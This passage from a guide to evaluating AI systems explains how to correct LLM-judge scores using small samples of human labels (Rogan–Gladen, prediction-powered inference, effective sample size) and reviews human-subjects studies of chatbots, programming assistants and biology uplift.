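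2. The system adds 48 existing metrics from earlier research and searches the whole collection for the 30 that best suit the task.
3. It scores the labelled outputs with all 30 and uses regression to find which scores predict the human labels. It keeps the best five and gives each a weight.
4. It writes a report with the weights, so that people can see what the metric rewards.

The regression method, partial least squares, can cope with many overlapping metrics and few labels. Performance levelled off at about 80 labels on the three datasets where the researchers tested this.

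The measure of success was Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of outputs that the metric and people put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For product descriptions, AutoMetrics had a tau of 0.38, against 0.27 for an ordinary LLM judge using the same model. Ignoring ties, this means ordering about 69% of pairs as people did, instead of 64%. With that model, AutoMetrics had the highest tau on all five tasks, though some of the leads were well within the margin of error. On whether programmers would accept a code suggestion, it reached only 0.15, or about 57% of pairs. With a weaker model, it did worse than chance (−0.03) on travel plans, a task with only 37 examples to learn from, while the ordinary judge got 0.20.

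With so few labels, some criteria will match the feedback by luck. In one test, the system learned from repeated attempts at 25 airline customer-service tasks and recommended five metrics. An automatic filter removed two because they had negative weights, meaning a higher score from the judge predicted a worse result. But the filter can't catch a criterion with a positive weight for a bad reason. If the answers physicians liked happened to contain more bullet points, the system might reward bullet points, and only someone who understands the task would know to delete that criterion. Ryan and colleagues therefore recommend that domain experts review the criteria.

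Teams should check the finished metric as they would any other judge, against labels not used to build it. Ryan and colleagues also found that metrics built with one LLM became less accurate when another LLM ran them, so a team that upgrades the LLM running its metric should rebuild the metric.

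## Correcting automated scores with a small sample of human labels

A team that has compared its judge with physicians knows roughly how often the judge is wrong and in which direction, and can use this to adjust the judge's score. The judge grades every answer, people label a small sample, and the team estimates the score people would have given if they had labelled every answer. This correction is worth making even when agreement looks high, because uncorrected judge scores can produce false findings at almost any level of agreement.

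### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The oldest correction comes from medicine, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges that pass or fail each answer.

The correction needs two numbers. *Sensitivity* is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad answers that it fails. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.95 and the specificity is 0.60, so the judge passes 95% of the good answers and 40% of the bad ones. If θ is the true share of good answers, then:

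judge's pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

θ = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 70% of the answers, the corrected rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55, or about 55%. At that rate, about 545 of 1,000 answers are good. The judge passes 95% of those (518) and 40% of the 455 bad ones (182), for a total of 700, which matches the 70% pass rate.

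This judge would pass 40% of the answers from a chatbot that got everything wrong, and only 95% from a perfect one. Its scores are therefore too high for most chatbots and slightly too low for those that are right more than 89% of the time. It also shrinks differences, so if a chatbot's accuracy improves by 10 points, its score rises by only 5.5.

### When the error rates are uncertain

Evaluators have to estimate sensitivity and specificity from labels. Suppose physicians labelled 100 answers good and 100 bad, and the judge passed 95 of the good ones and failed 60 of the bad ones. With only 100 bad answers, the true specificity could easily be from 50% to 70%. At 50% the corrected rate would be 44%, and at 70% it would be 62%.

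Lee and colleagues use an interval that accounts for all the sources of error. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the variance of the corrected rate is:

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / (sens + spec − 1)²

Here p is the judge's pass rate, n is the number of answers it graded, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers with human labels. If the judge graded 10,000 answers, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points. Nearly all of that comes from the 200 human labels, so having the judge grade a million answers would barely reduce it.

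The margin would have been narrower, at 7 points, if the team had ignored the judge and the physicians had labelled 200 randomly chosen answers. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate is more precise than one from the labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%, and a judge near that level helps only when about half of the answers are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

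They also give an example in which about 200 labels narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points, but it is unusually favourable. The judge passes 30% of all answers and 30% of bad ones, so the corrected rate is 0% and the interval can't extend below it. If the same judge passed 50% of all answers, the variance formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with 200 labels.

The formula divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which statisticians call Youden's J, so a smaller J magnifies errors in the pass rate more. In the chatbot example, J is 0.55, so an error of 1 point in the pass rate becomes an error of 1.8 points in the corrected rate. At a J of 0.1, it would become 10 points. At a J of 0, the judge passes good and bad answers equally often, and no formula can recover the true pass rate from its score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) recommends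 reporting J with its own confidence interval before anyone relies on a corrected score.

The formula can also produce impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied it to a film catalogue where only three labels determined the specificity, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle customers' transactions, the judge flagged no defects in a batch where people had confirmed 23. When the judge flags no defects, the corrected rate is zero or less, whatever the judge's error rates are.

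Simulation is a simple way to include the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The researchers drew new values for both rates 10,000 times, as if they had collected the labels again each time, and applied the formula to each draw along with a fresh sample of the papers under review. They used the middle 95% of the results as their interval and set any negative corrected rate to zero.

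### Reusing one correction for several models

Human labels are expensive, and measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity once, then using them for every model it grades, reduces the number needed. This works only if the judge's errors depend on whether an answer is good and not also on which model wrote the answer.

Judge X, which favoured long answers, is an example. Physicians accepted 80 of 100 answers from chatbot A and 70 of 100 from chatbot B, while the judge accepted 72 of A's and 78 of B's. Across both chatbots, the judge's sensitivity is 142/150 and its specificity is 42/50. Correcting with these shared rates gives 71% for A and 79% for B. This widens B's lead from 6 points to nearly 8, although A is actually 10 points better. With a separate sensitivity and specificity for each chatbot, the formula gives the correct rates, 80% for A and 70% for B.

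Fiedler found the same failure in real data. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. One judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. In one comparison that used shared error rates, the whole confidence interval was on the wrong side of zero. On the mathematics questions, the judges' error rates differed less between the two models, and the corrections worked fairly well. But a team can only find out how much the error rates differ by labelling some answers from each model, which is much of the work that sharing error rates was meant to save.

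### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, estimates the judge's average error directly, without needing its sensitivity or specificity, so it also works for scores out of five or 100.

Suppose a chatbot has given 1,000 answers and physicians have labelled 100 of them, chosen at random. They accept 70 of the 100. The judge accepts 82 of the same 100, and 78% of the other 900. On the labelled answers, the judge's rate is 12 points too high. Subtracting those 12 points from its rate on the other answers gives the PPI estimate:

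0.78 − (0.82 − 0.70) = 0.66

The same calculation can start from the physicians' labels. The physicians accepted 70% of their sample, but that sample seems to have been a little easier than the rest, since the judge accepted 82% of it and 78% of the rest. Subtracting the 4-point difference from 70% gives 66% again.

Put this way, it isn't obvious that the team should move the physicians' figure by the full 4 points. If the judge's scores are mostly noise, the 4 points are probably noise too. A refinement called PPI++ therefore multiplies the adjustment by a weight, λ (lambda):

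estimate = human mean + λ × (judge mean on unlabelled answers − judge mean on labelled answers)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. To find the best weight, write H for the human score of an answer, J for the judge's score, n for the number of labelled answers and u for the number of unlabelled ones. The variance of the estimate is:

Var(H)/n + λ² × Var(J) × (1/n + 1/u) − 2λ × Cov(H, J)/n

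The middle term is the noise that the judge's scores add, and the last term is the noise they remove by moving up and down with the human scores. Setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero gives:

best λ = Cov(H, J) / [Var(J) × (1 + n/u)]

In the example, suppose the judge accepted all 70 of the answers that the physicians accepted, plus 12 of the 30 that they rejected. The covariance is then 0.70 − 0.70 × 0.82 = 0.126 and the variance of the judge's scores is 0.82 × 0.18 = 0.148, so the best λ is about 0.77. Here is what each method makes of the same data:

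| Method | Estimate | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 78% | ±3 points, ignoring its bias |
| 100 human labels alone | 70% | ±9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 63% | ±12 points |
| PPI, λ = 1 | 66% | ±7 points |
| PPI, λ = 0.77 | 67% | ±7 points |

The judge alone gives the narrowest interval, but it is centred on the wrong value. PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction here, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this holds in general for large samples of pass/fail labels. The paper also shows that, for such labels, PPI with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be without further assumptions about the judge.

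### Why a poor judge does no harm

If physicians label a random sample, the labelled and unlabelled answers differ only by chance. On average over many possible samples, the judge's mean is the same for both groups, so the difference in brackets is zero and the estimate equals the human mean. This is true even if the judge favours long answers or scores answers at random. However, a poor judge makes the estimate less precise if λ is too large, and the best λ for a useless judge is 0.

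This is strictly true only when the team fixes λ in advance. Teams usually calculate λ from the same labels they use for the correction, which introduces a small error that shrinks as the number of labels grows.

The correction depends on the labelled answers being a random sample. Suppose half of the chatbot's answers are short and half are long, and the judge is accurate on short answers but its acceptance rate for long ones is 12 percentage points too high. Its overall score is 6 points too high. If the physicians label only short answers because they are quicker to read, they will find no error and the correction will be zero. Labelling 1,000 more short answers would make the team more confident in the score without making it more accurate. The correction can also be wrong if the labels come from conversations in which a user complained, or from cases that the judge marked as uncertain.

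The Rogan–Gladen correction can handle a labelled sample that is unrepresentative in its share of good answers. Suppose a team has an old set of labelled answers of which 80% were good, and its new chatbot gets only 50% right. The judge again has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60. It passes 84% of the old answers, which is 4 points too many, and 67.5% of the new ones. PPI with λ = 1 would subtract the 4 points and give 63.5%. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 50%, because it uses the judge's separate error rates on good and bad answers, which haven't changed. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. But their argument assumes that these error rates are the same for the new chatbot's answers as for the old ones, and Fiedler's biology questions show that this assumption can be badly wrong. A team that can get fresh labels should take a random sample of the new answers and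 use PPI.

### How many labels the judge is worth

Putting the best λ back into the variance formula gives a simple result. PPI with N_lab human labels is as precise as a larger number of labels without a judge. This number is the *effective sample size*:

N_eff = N_lab / (1 − ρ² × (1 − N_lab/N))

N is the total number of answers, labelled and unlabelled, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human scores. With 50 labels and 1,000 judge scores, a ρ² of 0.4 gives 50 / (1 − 0.4 × 0.95) = 50 / 0.62, or about 81 labels. At a ρ² of 0.6, the result is 50 / 0.43, or about 116.

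| ρ² | 50 labels, 1,000 judge scores | 50 labels, unlimited judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 62 | 63 |
| 0.4 | 81 | 83 |
| 0.6 | 116 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 208 | 250 |

Once there are many more judge scores than human labels, adding more scores helps little, and improving the judge helps much more. The benefit depends on the square of the correlation between judge scores and human labels, so ordinary judges are less useful than they might seem. For example, a correlation of 0.5 increases the effective number of labels by less than a third.

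For pass/fail labels, kappa gives a rough idea of ρ², because it equals the correlation ρ when the judge and the physicians pass the same share of answers. In that case, GPT-4.1's kappa of roughly 0.42 with the physicians on HealthBench would mean a ρ² of about 0.18. An estimate from 100 physician labels and an unlimited number of GPT-4.1 labels would then be about as precise as one from 122 physician labels alone. These figures are for single criteria, and the correlation between total scores for whole conversations could be higher or lower.

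### A procedure and some rules of thumb

Arawjo turns this into a procedure for researchers who want to compare systems or versions of a system, which the paper calls conditions:

1. Decide whether a judge is worthwhile. There should be far more answers than people can label, and the construct should be clear enough that people largely agree about it. Guess ρ² from earlier work with a similar judge, or try a range of values, and calculate the effective sample size.
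2. Tune the judge on separate data.
3. Choose the answers for human labelling at random within each condition. If all the systems answered the same questions, label every system's answer to the chosen questions.
4. Collect at least 30 human labels per condition. With fewer than 15, don't report corrected statistics at all.
5. Calculate ρ² on the labelled answers. Aim for at least 0.4. Below about 0.2, drop the judge and analyse the human labels alone, or improve the judge and test it on new data.
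6. Apply the correction however good the agreement looks.
7. Report the judge's exact version and prompt, how the answers were sampled, who the raters were, how well they agreed, ρ², the corrected result and the effective sample size.

The thresholds for ρ² come from simulations. At a ρ² of 0.4, the judge multiplied the effective number of labels by about 1.6 on average, and by about 1.4 at the low end. At 0.2, the worst-case gain was only 6%. Arawjo translates the two thresholds into kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43.

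A judge that falls below the lower threshold may not be worth the effort, but using it doesn't make the result invalid. At a ρ² of 0.2, a team with 30 physician labels would gain the equivalent of about seven more. A team with 1,000 could gain up to 250, which may be worth having, depending on what physicians charge.

It is also hard to tell whether a judge is above or below a threshold. If 30 labels give a ρ² of 0.4, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.65. Step 5 will identify judges that are clearly useless or clearly good, but many in between will pass or fail by luck.

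If the judge matches every human label, the correction treats it as flawless, which a small set of labels can't establish. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per condition, one that the judge scores slightly too high and one that it scores slightly too low. This keeps the average correction at zero but widens the interval. Anyone who adds these items should disclose it.

### A hidden improvement

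In Arawjo's simulation of a feedback tool, a student tests a plainer version of the feedback on transcripts of 60 practice job interviews. The plainer version is truly 1.5 points better, but a length-biased judge scores it 0.08 points lower, with a 95% interval for the difference from −1.15 to 0.98. The correction recovers the improvement.

The student then picks 15 transcripts at random and grades both versions of the feedback for each, without knowing which is which. After the correction, the plain version is 1.43 points ahead, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

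The correction didn't require the student to suspect that length was the problem. On the 15 labelled transcripts, the human scores favoured the plain version by more than the judge's scores did, and the correction applied that difference to the other 45. It would have done the same whatever had caused the difference, but it can only align the result with the human labels.

The estimate came within 0.07 points of the truth partly by luck, since this is one simulated dataset with only 15 labelled transcripts. The interval of about 0.9 points either way is a better guide to how precise such a correction is.

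### Six translation contests

Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested PPI on real human scores. They used six datasets from the WMT translation contests of 2022 to 2024, each with human scores for 11 to 17 systems' translations of 1,098 to 1,955 source texts. For each pair of systems, they treated the average difference in human scores over the whole dataset as the true difference. Then they estimated that difference using human scores for only 20 to 200 texts and automated scores for another 800, and repeated this 1,000 times.

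One of the metrics was GEMBA, which prompts an LLM to score translations. The 95% intervals computed from GEMBA's scores alone contained the true difference only about 30% of the time, but they were narrow, so they would have looked convincing. With PPI, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than intervals from the human scores alone.

They found that the share of human labels a metric saves is roughly the square of a correlation, as the formula for effective sample size implies. When comparing two systems, the evaluator uses the correlation between differences in scores. For each text, the evaluator subtracts one system's human score from the other's, does the same with the metric's scores, and correlates the two sets of differences. If the squared correlation is 0.4, about 40% fewer human labels give the same precision.

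A metric can correlate well with human scores and still be of little use for comparing two systems. If it gives low scores to every translation of a difficult sentence and high scores to every translation of an easy one, its scores will correlate with human scores, but they may not show which system translated the difficult sentence better. A metric that reliably gives the worse translation a higher score would still reduce the number of human labels needed, because PPI would give it a negative λ. A metric therefore doesn't have to agree with human judgement, as long as the relationship between the two is stable.

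Labelling the same texts for both systems was nearly always better than labelling different texts for each. With PPI, using different texts increased the variance by 11% on average in one dataset and by 167% in another.

The usual significance test for PPI, a Z-test, assumes that the estimate follows a bell curve and that its variance is known fairly well. With few labels, however, the estimates of the variance and of λ are unstable. In Gao and colleagues' simulations with occasional extreme scores, the Z-test produced too many false positives when there were few labels.

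Their remedy is a permutation test. If two systems are equally good, which one does better on a given text is a matter of chance, so the sign of each difference could just as well be reversed. The test reverses signs at random 1,000 times, recalculates the PPI estimate each time, and counts how often the result is at least as large as the observed difference. It doesn't assume a bell curve, but it does assume that the differences are spread symmetrically around their average. It also misses more real differences than the Z-test does. Arawjo deals with the same instability by shrinking λ when there are few labels, and found that tests corrected this way had about the right false positive rate with as few as 15 labels.

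### A limit of two

According to the formula for effective sample size, a judge with a ρ² of 0.9 would make 50 labels as useful as about 345. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that evaluators can't expect such a large gain when they test the newest models. If the judge agrees with the human labels no more often than the model being tested is right, ρ² is at most 0.5. The judge can then at most double the effective number of labels, however many answers it grades.

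Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right and the judge agrees with the human labels on 90 of the 100. The judge then makes as many mistakes as the model. If it misses five of the model's mistakes and wrongly rejects five good answers, ρ² is 0.20 and each human label is worth 1.25 labels used without the judge. A judge with 10 errors does best if it catches all 10 of the model's mistakes and wrongly rejects 10 good answers, which makes each label worth 1.8.

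Suppose the same judge grades a model that is right only 55% of the time, and again makes five errors of each kind. It still agrees with people on 90 of 100 answers, but ρ² is 0.64 and each human label is worth about 2.75 labels used without the judge. A judge may therefore save a team much less labelling on this year's model than on last year's, even if its agreement rate hasn't changed.

The proof depends on several conditions:

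- The human score for each answer is either right or wrong, and so is the judge's. Dorner and colleagues extend the limit to judges that give a probability, but only for PPI.
- The model is right at least as often as the judge agrees with the human labels, and the judge agrees at least half of the time.
- People label a uniformly random sample of answers.
- The estimate has to be unbiased whatever the judge's errors are.

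If the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model, the limit rises in proportion, to a factor of four with half as many mistakes and eight with a quarter as many. Actual savings are usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible saving on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and MT-Bench. It stayed below a factor of two except when leading models of 2024 judged Llama 2 7B, which was far weaker. Even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B, the saving was below two. Letting the judge express its confidence instead of giving a yes or no increased savings, but they still stayed below two for models about as good as the judge.

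Reports of larger savings are consistent with the proof because they come from settings that don't meet one of its conditions. Arawjo's simulations gave a factor of about 2.3 at a ρ² of 0.6, but a ρ² that high is only possible if the judge is more reliable than the model it grades. That can happen when judging is much easier than answering. A judge given a physician's rubric or the correct answer may make few mistakes when grading answers to a question it couldn't have answered itself. The judge can also be more reliable when a company uses a large model to grade a small, cheap one.

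*Correction of Errors in Preference Ratings from Automated Metrics for Text Generation* (Deriu, von Däniken and colleagues, 2023) reports ranking chatbots, translation systems and summarisers with about half the usual number of human ratings. Its method, a Bayesian relative of Rogan–Gladen, treats the metric's error rates as uncertain and updates its estimates of them as ratings come in. But the researchers also collected ratings in batches and stopped for each pair of systems as soon as one was clearly better. Some of the reduction may come from stopping early, which would also reduce the number of ratings needed without any automated metric.

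Earlier results fit the limit well. Dorner and colleagues report that studies using PPI to evaluate models rarely increased the effective sample size by more than 50%, and never doubled it. An equivalent method from 2018, when the available metrics were much worse, saved only about 10%.

The limit also applies to cheap human raters. A team could have crowdworkers grade every answer and use a few labels from physicians to correct those grades. If the crowdworkers misgrade answers more often than the chatbot gives wrong ones, this can at best halve the number of physicians' labels the team needs.

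### Putting bounds on the judge's errors

A team can get a more precise estimate than this limit allows if it accepts some bias. PPI assumes nothing about the judge, so with very few labels it can't rule out error rates that would be implausible for any reasonable judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) restricts the error rates to a plausible range.

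Their method finds the three numbers that together best explain all the human and judge labels: the model's failure rate, the share of failures that the judge catches, and the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The judge's two rates only have to lie within set bounds, so their exact values don't need to be known in advance. The bounds could come from earlier experience with the judge, but in the paper they come from the same human labels as the rest of the estimate. For example, if physicians have found 10 unsafe answers and the judge caught all of them, the bounds put the share of unsafe answers it catches between about 83% and 99%. More labels make the bounds narrower.

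On simulated and real data, the mean squared error, which counts both bias and random error, was up to about 9% lower than with the other methods. Matching that reduction by labelling more answers would take roughly 10% more labels. A second version groups the answers by how confident the judge is and sets separate bounds for each group. Its error was up to about 30% lower than that of the best alternative, equivalent to having about 40% more labels. The gains were largest when there were few labels.

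The drawback is that the bounds can be wrong. Shen and colleagues use 75% intervals, so each has roughly a one-in-four chance of missing the judge's true rate, and the chance that at least one of the two misses is about 44%. When that happens, the estimate shifts in one direction, and nothing in the result shows this. For a team deciding between two prompts by tomorrow with 20 labels, a smaller average error may be worth that risk. A hospital reporting how often its chatbot gives unsafe advice would do better to pay for more labels and use PPI.

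## Testing scores in studies with human participants

With a corrected score, a team can say that physicians would accept about 67% of its chatbot's answers, but not how many people those answers helped. Finding that out requires a *human-subjects study*, in which people use an AI system and researchers measure their behaviour or results.

A physician who approves the chatbot's reply to the woman with the aching calf can't tell whether she left out a symptom or whether she understood the advice. Even a correct reply that she understands makes no difference if she would have seen a doctor anyway.

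In an early study, *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues had people use four language models of the GPT-3 generation for five tasks, including crossword puzzles and question answering. Models that scored better in tests without users did not always work better when people used them. A developer who wants to rely on scores from such tests therefore has to run at least one study with people to check whether the scores track their experience. Later studies have used far more capable models, and several have randomly assigned people to work with or without AI.

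### Arms, outcomes and preregistration

Like an A/B test, a randomised study assigns people to groups, or *arms*, by chance, but one arm usually works without the AI system. For example, one arm might use the medical chatbot while the other, the control arm, uses whatever its members normally would, such as a search engine.

The researchers also run the model by itself on the same cases. Comparing its score with that of the people who used it shows how much performance is lost when people use the model. Comparing those people with the control arm shows whether the AI helped. Users can benefit substantially from a model even if they score far below it, as when the model scores 95% alone, its users score 60%, and the control arm scores 40%.

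Studies should measure an outcome that AI can improve only by helping people. Some studies of programmers counted lines of code, for example, but an AI tool can raise that count just by writing longer programs.

Researchers should also *preregister* the study, which means publishing the main outcome and the planned analysis before they see the results. If an AI tool has no effect and researchers test 20 unrelated outcomes, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant. Preregistering the main outcome prevents them from picking a significant one afterwards and presenting it as the one they set out to test.

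### The public and medical decisions

Bean, Payne and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, published a preregistered study of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in 2026. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks.) The 1,298 participants read scenarios written by doctors, such as a student getting a crippling headache on a night out, and had to say what might be wrong and what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used one chatbot model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use any method, and most used a search engine, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

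Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, and VentureBeat reported results from the preprint. These are the shares of cases with at least one relevant condition identified:

| Who identified a relevant condition | Share |
|---|---|
| The models, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| GPT-4o, at some point in its conversations with participants | 65.7% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% |
| Control arm | 47.0% |
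| Participants using a model | at most 34.5% |

VentureBeat's article also describes the control group as 76% more likely to identify the right condition. That figure probably compares odds, since 47.0% is only 36% more than 34.5%. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, compared with at most 44.2% for the people using them. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the AI users made no better decisions than the control group.

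Half of the loss came before GPT-4o had named the right condition and half came after, though this split is approximate because the 94.9% is an average over three models. Before that point, participants often left out details. One who was meant to have gallstones described severe stomach pain after a takeaway but not where it was, and Command R+ suggested indigestion. Wording also affected the advice. When two participants described the same brain bleed to GPT-4o, it advised urgent care for the one who had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" but suggested a migraine and a dark room to the one with a "terrible headache". After GPT-4o had named the right condition, many participants still left it out of their final answer, partly because the models mixed good suggestions with bad ones.

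The automated test score was 60 percentage points higher than the participants' score, even though both came from the same scenarios. Expert labels would have been closer but still too high, because a physician checking whether GPT-4o had mentioned a relevant condition would have passed about two-thirds of its conversations, nearly twice the share of participants who got the answer right. Measuring the rest of the gap required checking the participants' own conclusions. Thirty participants would have been enough to rule out a score near 95%, but far too few to compare the AI users with the control group.

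Because the participants were acting out scenarios, the 34.5% isn't an estimate for actual patients. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or be in too much pain to type. The comparison between arms is more trustworthy because everyone worked from the same scenarios.

Users who know more medicine can do much better. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases. Those with an LLM chose the correct top diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. Unlike many of the Oxford participants, the students knew which details of a case a diagnosis depends on.

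### Experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, 2025) randomised tasks instead of people. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, in projects they had worked on for five years on average. A coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The study measured how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so using AI to split the work into smaller pieces couldn't improve the result.

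Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% interval 2% to 39%). The raw averages differed by 34%, but the 19% estimate adjusts for the difficulty of the AI tasks, which happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts.

Nearly everyone had expected the opposite. The developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still estimated a 20% cut. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had read a detailed description of the study, predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The developers' forecasts for individual tasks correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, so they were reasonably good at estimating in general but misjudged the effect of AI. Companies that ask their staff how much time a tool saves them may get similarly mistaken estimates.

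Becker and colleagues contrast their result with strong benchmark scores in general, rather than one particular score, and with earlier experiments that used artificial tasks. In one of those experiments, developers built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. Anyone relying on this easier-to-gather evidence would have wrongly predicted that AI would speed up the developers in Becker and colleagues' study. Separate tests on some of the same projects came closest to a warning. In those tests, AI agents working alone often wrote the core of a feature correctly but left out documentation, tests or the project's required style. A grader who applied the maintainers' standards would have noticed the unfinished work, but not how long a developer would need to finish it. METR has since studied maintainers' decisions to merge such code.

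The study covered 16 people working on large, mature projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the size of the projects and the participants' familiarity with them both contributed to the slowdown. They warned against applying the result to new projects or later tools.

They were right about later tools. METR (2026) reported in February on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers. For the ten who had also taken part in the first study, tasks now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, tasks took 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

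METR considers even these figures unreliable, because developers had begun to refuse to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30–50% of those who joined said they withheld some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. If AI halves the time for five of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other five, a study will find no effect if the developer withholds the first five. Lower pay probably also made people choosier, and developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates, but can't say by how much.

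Surveys avoid the problem of refusals because respondents don't have to give up AI. In May, METR (2026) published a survey in which respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew how inaccurate the developers' estimates had been in the first study. The increase may well be real, but the survey relies on the same kind of self-report.

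### Novices in a biology laboratory

AI developers want to know whether their models could help untrained people do dangerous laboratory work, and have mostly relied on written tests of biological knowledge. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work for eight weeks with either the internet alone or the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

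The preregistered main outcome was completing a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without AI (6.6%). Leading models had already outscored experts on several written biology benchmarks. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without.

This is weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because there were only nine successes in total. The interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate to a quarter or more than doubled it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so a modest benefit is likely and a very large one is unlikely.

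The trial also shows why preregistration matters. On one task, among participants who attended nearly all the sessions, the AI arm did significantly better (p = 0.025). Without preregistration, researchers could have chosen this as their main result after seeing the data.

In a cheaper study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered questions and solved problems on a computer, and access to LLMs raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. (The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that is a ratio of odds.) The tasks and participants differed from those in Hong and colleagues' study, so the two results don't contradict each other. But anyone who took the computer tasks as a stand-in for laboratory work would have expected a much larger effect than Hong and colleagues found. Including people in a study therefore isn't enough to tie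 scores to real-world performance if the outcome is still a written test.

### Learning as the outcome

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested whether people learn less when AI does part of their work. They asked 52 software engineers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant that could write correct code for the tasks. On a quiz afterwards, the engineers with the assistant averaged 50% and the others averaged 67%. Those with the assistant didn't complete the tasks significantly faster.

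An automated test would have given this assistant full marks, and so would a software expert reading its code. Both would have missed what the engineers could do without the assistant. The study was small and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it doesn't establish how much the engineers would have known a month later. The quiz may not matter to a company that only wants the code, but schools set such tasks to teach what the quiz measures.

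### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow, so many evaluators have an LLM play the user. The Oxford team tried this with its own scenarios, telling an LLM to act as the patient, use lay language, keep its messages short, and not draw on medical knowledge or invent symptoms. These simulated patients identified a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, while people using the same models did so at most 34.5% of the time.

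Because of the error, a developer who compared the simulated patients with the control arm, which scored 47.0%, would have concluded that the chatbots helped. Real users who had the chatbots did worse than the control arm on this measure.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 people with 31 user simulators on 165 tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles customers' requests. The simulated customers were too cooperative, wrote in much the same style, and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity, so agents succeeded more often with them than with people. The simulated customers also gave more positive feedback than people did.

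*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on the benchmark's retail tasks. Simulated users made agents look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones, so a team can't correct the scores by subtracting a fixed number of points. The simulated users were the poorest match for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so a team that relied on them would know least about how well its product serves those customers.

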